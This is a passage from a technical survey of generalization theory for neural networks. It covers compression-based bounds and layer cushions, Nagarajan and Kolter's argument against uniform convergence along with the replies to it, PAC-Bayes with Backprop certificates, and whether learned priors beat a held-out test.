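where x is the layer's input and ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The first matrix in the example has a cushion of 0.1 and the second has a cushion of 1, the maximum. A high cushion means that the layer passes on the signal much better than it passes on noise.

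The interlayer cushion is the same ratio for the part of the network from one layer to a later one, with that part replaced by its linear approximation at each training example. It measures how well later layers damp an error made in an earlier layer. The theorem also requires the network to respond almost linearly to small errors, and its bound gets weaker as the activation functions remove more of the signal.

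The compression method makes errors of the kind that these layers damp. For each weight matrix, it draws random matrices with entries of +1 and −1, which form the helper string, and stores one number per random matrix, the inner product with the weights. Recombining the random matrices in these proportions gives an approximation to A whose error behaves like Gaussian noise. The higher the cushions, the fewer numbers the method has to store. For a fully connected network with L layers, the bound is

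R(g) ≤ r_γ(f) + Õ( √( c²L²F²·Σᵢ 1/(μᵢ²νᵢ²) / (γ²n) ) ),

where μᵢ is the cushion of layer i, νᵢ is the smallest interlayer cushion from layer i upward, F is the largest norm of the network's output on a training example, and c measures how much the activation functions shrink the signal. The Õ hides constants and logarithms.

In VGG-19, the layer cushions were much larger after training than in a network with random weights, especially from the eighth layer upward, where most of the weights are. The other properties stayed favourable, so Arora and colleagues concluded that the layer cushion drives generalization.

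They also trained two copies of AlexNet, an older image classifier, one on the true CIFAR-10 labels and one on randomly shuffled labels. Both reached 100 percent training accuracy, but validation accuracy was 77.22 percent for the first and 9.86 percent, about chance, for the second. The network trained on true labels had larger layer cushions, and its activation functions removed less of the signal. The cushions, which can be measured on the training data alone, therefore distinguished two networks with the same training accuracy.

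VGG-19's training error was almost zero after 120 passes through the data, but its test error kept falling with further training. The bound kept falling too, though by less than the test error, and Arora and colleagues write that it captures only part of the phenomenon. These results show that larger cushions accompany better generalization in two architectures, but they don't show that large cushions cause it, because nobody changed the cushions while holding everything else fixed.

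### The size of the bound

Arora and colleagues report how many effective parameters their bound assigns to some of VGG-19's layers:

| Layer | Actual weights | Effective parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 1.0% |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 1.1% |
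| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% |

The later layers compress to between 1 and 3 percent of their size, but layers 4 and 6 have several times more effective parameters than actual ones. These seven layers alone have 4.2 million effective parameters, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The square root of the ratio is about 9, which would mean a bound of 900 percent, and the table leaves out the factors for depth, logarithms and constants. The bound is therefore vacuous by a wide margin. It still improved on earlier bounds based on weight norms, the best of which came to about 10¹⁵ on the same network, while this one comes to millions.

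Dziugaite and Roy's argument against vacuous bounds implies that the theorem cannot show that large cushions keep this network's error low. The evidence for that explanation must then come from the experiments, though the theorem gives a reason to measure the cushions.

The guarantee also covers only the compressed network g. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same limitation. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, extended the bounds to the original network, f. Arora and colleagues require g to imitate f on the training examples, while Grønlund and colleagues require the random compression to preserve f's output, with high probability, on any given input, including new ones. If g rarely errs on new data and nearly always agrees with f there, f rarely errs either. Some properties, such as the cushions,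 may not carry over to a new input, so they require this agreement only on inputs where those properties stay within set limits. The extension makes the guarantee cover f, but the bound remains uninformative while the number of effective parameters is far above the number of examples.

### Bounds that grow with the data

Even a vacuous bound could help explain generalization if it rose and fell with the true error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether bounds based on weight norms do this. They trained five-layer fully connected networks on MNIST samples of different sizes. To make the networks comparable, they stopped training each one when it classified 99 percent of its training data correctly by a margin of at least 10.

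When SGD updated the weights after every example, the test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, where n is the number of training examples. The distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' largest stretching factors grew in proportion to n. Two well-known bounds that contain these quantities therefore grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, sixteen times as much data would reduce the test error to less than a third of its value and increase the bounds more than sixfold. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

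The growing distance is also a problem for PAC-Bayes bounds with a prior centred on the initial weights, because their KL term contains the squared distance. If the distance grows as n^0.4 and the noise level stays fixed, the KL term per example falls only as n^−0.2, which is a factor of about four for a thousandfold increase in data. That gain would disappear if the network's noise tolerance halved over the same increase. Fan and colleagues measured a 3.6-fold drop in tolerance over such a range, on MNIST networks that were trained differently. If both rates held for the same network, the KL term per example would rise.

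A different fixed centre for the prior would not solve the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter also trained networks from the same initial weights on two independent samples, and the distance between the two solutions grew with n in a similar way. Any centre chosen without the data must be at least half that distance from one of the solutions.

### A classifier that generalizes without uniform convergence

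Nagarajan and Kolter traced the trouble to uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all these bounds. A uniform convergence bound is a single number that, for most samples, limits the gap between risk and empirical risk for every classifier in a class at once. The finite-class bound is the simplest example. Removing classifiers that the learning algorithm never produces can tighten such a bound. Nagarajan and Kolter removed as many as possible, keeping only those the algorithm outputs on typical samples. They then constructed a problem in which even this bound is almost 100 percent, although the true error is close to zero.

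Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a short part that carries the label and a long part of pure Gaussian noise, which has many more dimensions than there are training examples. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step. The weights on the short part then point in the correct direction, and the weights on the long part are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label, +1 or −1.

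With the constants in the paper, the short part adds 4 to the score of every example, where a positive score means a correct classification. The noise part adds about 32 on a training example, because the weights contain that example's noise. On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the weights, and in high enough dimension it adds close to zero. Training examples score about 36 and new ones about 4, so the classifier is nearly always right on both.

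If we reverse the noise in every training example and leave the short parts and labels alone, the noise part contributes −32, the score becomes −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, this bad sample is as likely as the original one. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share of unlucky samples, but it has to exclude the same ones for every classifier. Since each sample is the bad sample for some other classifier, the bound can't exclude them all. It must then cover a classifier with a risk near zero and an empirical risk of 100 percent, so the bound is close to 100 percent.

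Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, because its decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to include the nearby point on the other sphere. From such examples, they conjectured that SGD finds solutions that generalize because they are simple on a large scale, but that small fluctuations near the training data prevent uniform convergence from explaining this generalization.

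Nagarajan and Kolter's paper received an Outstanding New Directions award at NeurIPS 2019, although one reviewer whose comments NeurIPS published did not think the claim in its title was correct.

### How far the result reaches PAC-Bayes bounds

In the bad sample, the empirical risk is far above the true risk. For a guarantee, only the opposite case matters, in which a classifier looks better on the sample than it is. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) stresses this point and notes that no such impossibility result can hold for one-sided bounds. In the linear example, every remaining classifier has risk close to zero, so a one-sided bound close to zero is valid. But stating that bound requires first proving in some other way that these classifiers have low risk, so the bound explains nothing.

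Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds for ordinary, non-random networks are effectively two-sided, even though they give only an upper limit on the risk. Such a bound controls kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)), which is small only if the empirical error r(Q) and the risk R(Q) are close, whichever is larger. There are two standard ways to turn a bound for the randomized classifier into one for a single network. One adds the difference in error between the network and its noisy versions, and the other uses noise too weak to overcome a set margin. In the linear example, Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the best possible bound of the first kind is at least about 22 percent, and that of the second kind is close to 100 percent.

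These theorems do not cover a certificate for the randomized classifier itself, such as Dziugaite and Roy's. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that adding noise, compressing a network or optimizing a bound may work because it suppresses the small fluctuations. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters, low error and a good bound. That bound does not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that no uniform convergence argument can extend it to the original. Their result is compatible with Grønlund and colleagues' extension because that extension requires the compression to leave the outputs nearly unchanged, and removing the noise weights changes a training example's score from 36 to 4.

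*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) still cites the result as an argument that uniform convergence is insufficient for deep learning. It treats PAC-Bayes bounds separately, and observes that optimizing the prior along the training trajectory makes their KL term meaningful at practical scale. The bound then depends on the path training took.

### Replies

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the counterexample but apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second classifier Q that resembles the learned classifier h. On average over samples, the gap between risk and empirical risk splits into three parts:

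R(h) − r(h) = [R(h) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − r(Q)] + [r(Q) − r(h)].

Only the middle part needs uniform convergence, and Q can be simpler than h.

They illustrate this with inputs that are strings of bits. Their classifier errs only on the opposite of each training input, the string with every bit flipped. Its risk is tiny, but uniform convergence fails because the set of opposites is as likely to be drawn as the training set itself. The surrogate redraws the first k bits of every training input at random for each prediction. It then errs on the opposite of a training input only when the redrawn bits match the original ones, so its error on the set of opposites falls to about 2^−k. For 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, redrawing 20 bits is enough for their formula to limit the average gap to about 1.4 percent.

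This surrogate has the same average risk as the original classifier, because the redrawn training inputs come from the same distribution as the real ones. A PAC-Bayes posterior is also a kind of surrogate, but no theorem guarantees that its risk matches the original network's. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, the randomized classifier erred about twice as often as the SGD network. A certificate for the randomized classifier is therefore informative about the SGD network only if one can also explain the difference in their error rates.

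Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, looked for the cause of the failure on the two spheres. The networks they analysed have only one bias term, a constant added at the output. Without it, stretching an input only stretches the output, so the network would give the same label to two points in the same direction, one on each sphere. They proved for infinitely wide networks that the failure occurs when the output bias is small and that a larger bias removes it, and experiments confirmed this. They therefore attribute the failure to the dataset and the architecture's reliance on direction, and doubt that it matters for more realistic data. Their analysis does not apply to the linear example, whose proof does not involve a neural network.

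Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, showed that even one-sided bounds fail under the slightly stronger assumption that a bound must work for a whole family of problems, because its designer would not know in advance which direction carries the label. Suppose the algorithm in Nagarajan and Kolter's example had trained on the same noise but with the signal reversed. On the actual sample, its classifier would score −4 + 32 = 28 and make no errors, but on new data it would score about −4 and nearly always be wrong. A designer who doesn't know the signal's direction cannot exclude this classifier.

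Glasgow and colleagues then proved generalization in a closely related linear problem without relying on uniform convergence. They used the margin, the distance by which a classifier separates the training examples from its decision boundary. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, any classifier whose margin is close to the largest possible one has almost no test error, even though it also memorizes noise, because it can only get that close by using the signal as well. A classifier with half the maximum margin may fail completely, and classical margin bounds cannot capture such a sharp difference. Glasgow and colleagues proved a similar result for a two-layer neural network, again on synthetic data. A nearly maximal margin is the kind of simple property that Arora and colleagues wanted theorists to find, but these theorems establish its role only for two artificial problems.

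## Training on tighter bounds: PAC-Bayes with Backprop

Arora and colleagues gave up tightness in the hope of insight, whereas Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues sought tight certificates in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2021). They kept Dziugaite and Roy's method of minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound by gradient descent, but used tighter bounds, better priors and larger networks. They call the method PAC-Bayes with Backprop, after backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradients. Their paper is the main test of whether one objective can produce both an accurate network and a certificate close to its true error.

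### Three objectives from the kl bound

Write r for the empirical risk r(Q), p for the risk R(Q), and

B = ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The kl bound, in a version that Andreas Maurer sharpened in 2004, guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that kl(r‖p) ≤ B for every posterior Q. The largest p that satisfies this inequality has no closed-form formula, though a computer can find it numerically. To get a training objective, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore replace kl(r‖p) with a smaller, simpler expression that can be solved for p.

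Dziugaite and Roy's square-root form, which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call the classic bound, follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(r‖p) ≥ 2(p − r)²:

p ≤ r + √(B/2).

A refined version of Pinsker's inequality states that kl(r‖p) ≥ (p − r)²/(2p) when r is less than p. Combined with the kl bound, it gives p − r ≤ √(2pB), which has the unknown risk on both sides. But this is a quadratic inequality in √p, and solving it gives the quadratic bound, which Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari introduced in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019):

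p ≤ ( √(r + B/2) + √(B/2) )².

The lambda bound, which Thiemann and co-authors published in 2017, follows from the same inequality. For any λ between 0 and 2, √(2pB) is at most λp/2 + B/λ, and therefore

p ≤ ( r + B/λ ) / ( 1 − λ/2 ).

Unlike the temperature in Catoni's bound, this λ enters through algebra after the probabilistic part of the proof, so the trainer can tune it on the sample without any correction.

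The two versions of Pinsker's inequality agree at p = 1/4. The refined version is stronger below that point, so the quadratic bound is tighter than the classic one when the quadratic bound's value is under 25 percent, and looser when it is over. The difference is largest when errors are rare. If the posterior makes no errors on the sample, the classic bound is √(B/2), the quadratic bound is 2B, and the exact kl limit is about B.

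Suppose the certificate uses 30,000 examples, the empirical risk is 2 percent, the KL term is 100 nats and δ is 0.025. The logarithm in B is 9.5, so B is 109.5/30,000, or 0.00365. The classic bound is 0.02 + 0.043, or 6.3 percent. The quadratic bound is (0.148 + 0.043)², or 3.6 percent, and solving the kl inequality numerically gives 3.4 percent. The lambda bound is also 3.6 percent at the best λ, about 0.45, because its minimum over λ always equals the quadratic bound.

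During training, the slope of the bound matters more than its value. Correcting one misclassified example lowers r by 1/n, and removing one nat from the KL term lowers B by 1/n. Near the values used here, removing one nat lowers the classic bound as much as correcting 5.9 examples, compared with 2.2 for the quadratic bound and 1.8 for the exact kl limit. Training on the classic bound therefore keeps the posterior closer to the prior than training on the kl bound would, and loses some accuracy as a result.

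### From objective to certificate

As in Dziugaite and Roy's method, the prior is a Gaussian with one noise level, σ₀, and the posterior has a separate mean μ and noise level σ for each weight. The prior is centred on either the random initial weights or weights learned by ordinary training on part of the training data. The posterior starts equal to the prior.

These bounds need a loss between 0 and 1. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label, and it has no upper limit. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore raise any probability below 0.00001 to that value and divide the loss by ln(100,000), about 11.5. The loss is then 0.06 when the correct label gets a probability of one half, and 1 when it gets 0.00001 or less.

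Each training step begins with a draw of standard Gaussian noise V, one number for each weight. The network's weights for that step are

W = μ + σ·V, with σ = ln(1 + exp(ρ)),

where the formula for σ keeps it positive whatever the value of ρ. This way of writing a random draw, called reparameterization, puts all the randomness into V, so W varies smoothly with μ and ρ. The algorithm runs a batch of 250 images through the network and computes the objective from their average loss and the exact KL term. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to W. The same gradient applies to μ, and multiplying it by V and by the slope of σ gives the gradient for ρ. The algorithm adds the gradients that come from the KL term and updates both.

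With a learned prior, all the data still contribute to training. On MNIST, the prior is trained on 30,000 images and the posterior on all 60,000. The certificate is computed on the 30,000 images that were not used to train the prior. It is valid because only the prior has to be independent of those images.

The training objective bounds only the rescaled cross-entropy, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certify the error rate separately after training, with the kl bound and 150,000 sampled networks, as Dziugaite and Roy did. They use the same bound for every posterior, whichever objective produced it, so a lower certificate means that the objective found a better posterior.

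They also choose settings such as σ₀ and the learning rates by picking the run with the lowest certificate, so they don't need a validation set. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training data, runs with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors. Choosing among several priors strictly requires a correction, which they judge too small to matter. Correcting for all 210 combinations of settings in their grid that affect the prior would add 5.3 nats, raising their best MNIST certificate by about 0.1 percentage points.

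### Certificates and test errors

The table shows the lowest certificate for each network and prior. The quadratic objective produced these certificates on MNIST, and the classic objective produced them on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the test error of an ordinary network with the same architecture, trained to minimize cross-entropy.

| Network | Prior | KL term (nats, approx.) | Certificate | Test error | Test error, ordinary training |
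|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Initial weights | 8,300 | 31.6% | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, fully connected | Learned on 50% of data | 30 | 2.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Initial weights | 6,200 | 21.7% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Learned on 50% | 3 | 1.55% | 1.04% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | Learned on 70% | 6 | 23.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | Learned on 70% | 3 | 17.6% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
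| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Learned on 50% | 18 | 19.5% | 16.9% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Learned on 70% | 5 | 16.7% | 14.8% | 14.1% |

With learned priors, a single procedure produces both an accurate network and a tight certificate. In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy used a different kind of learned prior. Their lowest reported certificate for the fully connected MNIST network was 21 percent, for a classifier with 12 percent test error.

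With data-free priors, the certificates are many times looser. The paper reports no such certificate for CIFAR-10. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) later trained three small networks on that dataset with a version of the quadratic objective. Two got certificates of 82 and 84 percent, and the third got one above 90 percent, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. Larger networks did no better, and their posteriors never moved away from the prior.

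Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues credit their tighter certificates to the tighter bounds and their training strategy, but in their results the prior seems to matter far more. On the fully connected MNIST network, replacing the classic objective with the quadratic one lowered the certificate from 33.0 to 31.6 percent with a data-free prior, and from 2.84 to 2.79 percent with a learned one. With the quadratic objective, learning the prior lowered the certificate from 31.6 to 2.79 percent. The quadratic objective also reduced the test error from 14.1 to 9.2 percent when the prior was data-free.

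The learned priors are already so accurate that training on the bound barely improves them. In the convolutional MNIST network, the prior's central weights had a test error of 1.04 percent, the same as the final classifier. In the 15-layer CIFAR-10 network, the error fell from 14.9 to 14.8 percent. Because the KL terms are only 3 to 5 nats, most of the gap between training error and certificate comes from the ordinary uncertainty of a finite sample, so a plain held-out test might do as well.

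This may also be why the classic objective gave the lowest certificates on CIFAR-10. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that the classic bound is tighter when the risk is above 25 percent, but the 15-layer network's risk is only about 15 percent. A likelier reason is that the classic objective penalizes movement away from the prior more heavily. With 70 percent of the data used for the prior, the KL term was about 5 nats under the classic objective and about 42 under the quadratic one. With the additional 37 nats, training error fell by only 0.35 points, and the certificate rose from 16.7 to 18.1 percent.

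### The price in accuracy and computation

Ordinary training remained slightly more accurate in every row of the table. With learned priors, the difference was between 0.1 and 2.8 percentage points. The lambda objective would have made it smaller, since it usually gave a lower test error than the quadratic one, though with a looser certificate. On the 13-layer CIFAR-10 network, its test error was 15.4 percent, slightly below the 15.7 percent of ordinary training. Since the two bounds coincide at the best λ, the two objectives presumably gave different results because λ, which starts at 1 and is updated by its own gradient descent, did not reach its best value. When λ is too large, the objective penalizes the KL term too little.

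With a data-free prior, the trainer has to choose between accuracy and a tight certificate. Reducing the weight of the KL term in the quadratic objective lowered the convolutional MNIST network's test error from 5.1 to 3.1 percent but raised its certificate from 21.7 to 28.2 percent. The Bayesian-inspired method with a tunable KL factor had an even lower test error, 1.5 percent, but a higher certificate, 36.5 percent.

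The problem is worse with little data. In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) trained on six data sets and varied the share of data used for the prior. On Bioresponse, a two-class problem with 3,751 examples, minimizing the bound from a data-free prior gave a test error of 49.4 percent, close to chance, while ordinary training gave 22.9 percent. With so few examples, each nat of KL adds a lot to the bound, so the posterior stays close to the prior.

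Learning the prior from data helps here too, but it leaves fewer examples for computing the certificate. On Spambase, which has about 3,700 training examples, the certificate fell from 48.5 percent with a data-free prior to 12.7 percent when half the data was used to learn the prior. It rose to 18.2 percent when 90 percent of the data was used, because fewer than 400 examples remained to compute it. With half the data used for the prior, the test error was 6.5 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for ordinary training. The method is therefore weakest on small data sets, where a certificate that needs no test set would be most useful.

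The method is practical for small networks but scales poorly. Training stores and adjusts two numbers per weight instead of one, and each gradient step takes up to twice as much computation as an ordinary one. Certification takes more computation than training. Taken literally, the formula requires running each of the 150,000 sampled networks on every image used for the certificate. For MNIST with a learned prior, that is 4.5 billion classifications, compared with 6 million for training the posterior for 100 passes through the data. Sampling fewer networks would loosen the certificate. Before the PAC-Bayes penalty, an observed error of 1.2 percent gives an upper limit of about 1.3 percent with 150,000 networks and 2.7 percent with 1,000.

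Training on the bound seems to resist overfitting. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had to use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to keep the prior from overfitting. But training the posterior for up to 1,000 passes over the data did not noticeably worsen its test error or certificate.

### Closing the accuracy gap

Capping the cross-entropy may itself cost some accuracy. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, derived a bound that works with the ordinary, uncapped loss. For a positive number γ in a range chosen beforehand, it has the form

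R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (γn) + γK,

where R and r now stand for average losses instead of error rates. K limits how far the loss can fall below its average for networks drawn from the prior. Earlier bounds of this type used one K for all priors. Here K depends on the prior's noise level, which makes it much smaller for the priors that training actually favours. The algorithm estimates K for a range of noise levels before training and then adjusts the posterior, γ and the prior's noise levels together, with a separate prior noise level for each layer in the best-performing version.

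On CIFAR-10, with the architectures from the 2021 paper, the new method reached 85.5 percent accuracy with the 9-layer network and 87.6 percent with the 15-layer network, compared with 79.4 and 85.5 percent for the best of the three earlier bound-based objectives. Much of the gain came from the new bound, since the same algorithm with two older bounds for unbounded losses reached only about 78.5 percent on the 9-layer network.

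It also roughly matched ordinary training on larger standard networks. Without data augmentation, ResNet-34 reached 90.9 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.0 for the best ordinary training method, and VGG-13 reached 89.7 percent, compared with 90.2. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, its accuracy across five networks ranged from 2.2 points below ordinary training to 4.9 points above. Zhang and colleagues had tuned the ordinary methods on the test set, which if anything favours those methods. Their method also needed less tuning. When they raised the batch size from 128 to 2,048, its accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points, while SGD's fell by 2.5 to 6.8 points.

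Much of this accuracy comes without a certificate. Minimizing the bound often failed to fit the training data completely, so Zhang and colleagues added a second stage that drops the KL term and trains the network with the noise levels from the first stage, which means nothing keeps the bound small. They also make predictions with the posterior's mean weights, which the bound does not cover. Because K is estimated from the data, even the first stage's bound is not a strict guarantee. The results show that a PAC-Bayes bound can be a good training objective, almost matching carefully tuned ordinary training, but not that one model can have both this accuracy and a tight certificate.

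Theory gives only a limited explanation of why such training works. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Demystify Optimization and Generalization of Over-parameterized PAC-Bayesian Learning* that for extremely wide networks, gradient descent on a simplified objective converges to the solution of kernel ridge regression, a classical statistical method. But their proof requires the width to grow with the sixth power of the number of examples, which for MNIST would be more than 10²⁸ units.

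### Tightening the certificates

All these methods train on a smooth substitute for the error rate, although the certificate depends on errors. Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet found a way around this in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021). The error count of any single network has no useful gradient, but the average error over the posterior does. Suppose the weights of the last layer are independent Gaussians. Once the values in the layer before are fixed, the network's output scores are Gaussian too. With two classes, if the correct class has a score with mean M₁ and variance V₁ and the other has M₂ and V₂, the probability of an error is

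Φ( (M₂ − M₁) / √(V₁ + V₂) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This varies smoothly with the means and noise levels of the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it directly. For more classes, similar formulas give estimates that are correct on average. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both data-free and learned priors, the method outperformed the standard objectives of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues every time.

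García-Pérez and colleagues returned to the bounds themselves and found two formulas that are always tighter than the quadratic bound. One of them is

p ≤ r + B + √(2rB).

In the worked example, this lowers the limit only from 3.63 to 3.57 percent, while the exact kl limit is 3.44 percent. They also showed that training does not need a formula for p. Differentiating the equation kl(r‖p) = B gives the slope of the exact kl limit, so gradient descent can minimize that limit directly. To handle the mismatch between cross-entropy and errors, they estimated during training how many errors correspond to a given loss and used this ratio to rescale the loss gradient.

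On CIFAR-10 with data-free priors, these changes lowered the certificates of the three small networks to between 74 and 76 percent. However, the networks still misclassified more than half of their training images, and the largest had only about 316,000 weights.

On MNIST, with a fully connected network and data-free priors, the three objectives gave certificates of 32.5 to 34.5 percent after the correction for errors. When García-Pérez and colleagues also tuned the weight of the KL term, all three gave 31.5 percent. This suggests that the form of the objective matters mainly through how heavily it weights KL relative to errors, which the trainer can also adjust by hand. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had obtained almost the same certificate, 31.6 percent, for the same architecture four years earlier. Better formulas and gradients therefore seem unlikely to improve certificates much on this problem,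 at least with independent Gaussian weights.

García-Pérez and colleagues think PAC-Bayes theory in its present state is very unlikely to explain why deep learning works so well, because the KL term grows with the number of weights, while far fewer directions may matter to the network's behaviour. They left learned priors out of their study because, on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, they consider that approach equivalent to an ordinary split into training and test data, but more complicated.

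### The distance to current models

Without optimization, weight-based bounds fail on even smaller networks. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports that classical weight-based bounds exceed 100 percent on MNIST once a network has about 100,000 weights. Training on the bound helps, since the fully connected MNIST network with a certificate of 31.6 percent has more than 800,000 weights.

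The choice of prior also affects the bound, perhaps more than the number of weights does. *Information on trajectories* (2026) reports bounds for a trained CIFAR-10 network in which only the 650 last-layer weights were random. The network's held-out error was 7.8 percent. The bound was about 4,200 percent with a narrow prior centred on zero, and 15.3 percent with the prior centred on the trained weights. The 15-layer network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues has about 13 million weights, but with a learned prior its KL term was only about 5 nats.

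A learned prior can therefore make the bound small for a large network, but nearly all the learning then has to happen in ordinary training. Training on a bound is no longer necessary for a competitive certificate. In October 2026, *Escaping Parameter Space* reported a certificate of 12.4 percent on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way, well below the 16.7 percent from 2021 for a different architecture.

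The method has spread to other kinds of learning. For example, *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) applies kl-based certificates to reinforcement learning. But the networks in the main PAC-Bayes with Backprop experiments are small by current standards. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, over ten thousand times as many as the 15-layer network. Training one on a PAC-Bayes bound in this form would double the number of trainable parameters, and certifying it in the same way would require running 150,000 noisy copies of the model on the certification data.

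## Are certificates with learned priors better than a held-out test?

When PAC-Bayes with Backprop used a learned prior, it produced networks whose certificates were only 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points above their test errors. But each certificate required thousands of labelled examples that had not been used to learn the prior, and a held-out test could have used the same examples. A learned prior is therefore worth using only if it gives a tighter guarantee than that test, a better classifier, or some insight that the test doesn't provide.

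### How the data are divided

A learned prior requires splitting the training data into two parts, A and B.

1. Ordinary training on A produces the centre of the prior.
2. Training on A and B together, starting from the prior, produces the posterior.
3. The bound takes its empirical risk from B alone, and divides the KL term by the number of examples in B.

The posterior therefore learns from all the data, whereas a network with a held-out test never learns from the test part.

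Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed the split in 2007, and noticed that it does not always tighten the bound. If B is half of the data, the KL divergence is divided by half as many examples, so the learned prior has to cut the divergence by more than half to help.

### Why a learned prior can beat every data-free one

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, asked how good a data-free prior could possibly be. They used a linear bound, which for a fixed β between 0 and 1 reads

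R(Q) ≤ r(Q)/β + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2β(1 − β)n ).

If the training algorithm is fixed, the posterior depends only on the sample. The prior that makes this bound lowest on average is then the posterior averaged over random draws of the sample. Dziugaite and colleagues call it the oracle prior, because computing it would require knowing the data distribution. With this prior, the average KL term equals the mutual information I(W; S) between the weights W and the sample S, which measures how much information the weights contain about the sample.

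If the prior may also depend on A, the best choice is the average of the posteriors over all samples that contain A. The average KL term then falls to I(W; S | A), the information the weights carry about the sample given A.

A toy case shows the trade-off. Suppose training can end in ten equally likely places, depending on the sample. The oracle prior gives each a probability of one tenth, so the KL term is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If knowing half of the sample narrows the ten places to two, the KL term falls to 0.7 nats. The bound now divides this by half as many examples, so it is equivalent to 1.4 nats on the full sample, which is still an improvement. If knowing half of the sample only narrows the places to five, the KL term is 1.6 nats, equivalent to 3.2 on the full sample, and the split makes the bound worse.

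Dziugaite and colleagues prove the general rule. With n examples in all and k of them in B, the prior that uses A gives a bound at least as tight, on average, exactly when

I(W; S)/n − I(W; S | A)/k ≥ 2(1 − β)·b + ln(1/δ)·(1/k − 1/n).

Here b is the empirical risk on B minus the empirical risk on the whole sample, and the last term is the penalty for estimating the risk from fewer examples.

By the chain rule for mutual information, the left side is positive only if the examples in A carry more information per example about the final weights than those in B. An algorithm that treats all examples alike never meets this condition if the prior can take any form. The theorem therefore requires some examples to influence the final weights more than others, which may happen with SGD because the early steps of training tend to matter most.

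To show that the effect can be large, Dziugaite and colleagues adapted Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, whose weights accumulate noise from the training inputs. They gave it 100 training examples and a step size of 1/t at step t, so the first example moves the weights a hundred times as far as the last. The oracle prior gives a vacuous bound here, even though it is chosen with perfect knowledge of the data distribution. A prior that also uses the first 24 examples gives a bound of about 15 percent.

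That is a strong result about one artificial problem and one kind of bound. In practice nobody has the oracle prior, and the usual data-free alternative is a Gaussian around the random initial weights, which is much easier to beat. When Dziugaite and colleagues trained a fully connected MNIST network on a bound with that prior, they got a certificate of 30.3 percent and a test error of 11.6 percent. Learning the prior from 70 percent of the data lowered these to 3.1 and 2.2 percent. (Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari had reported a data-free certificate of 2.3 percent for the same architecture in 2019. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce it, even after corresponding with them.)

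### As the prior improves, the bound becomes a held-out bound

The objection to all this starts from the step in which the posterior learns from B. The better the prior already is, the less the posterior can gain by moving away from it, while each nat of movement costs as much as before. At some point the best posterior is the prior itself. The KL term is then zero, and the kl bound says

kl(r‖p) ≤ ln(2√k/δ) / k,

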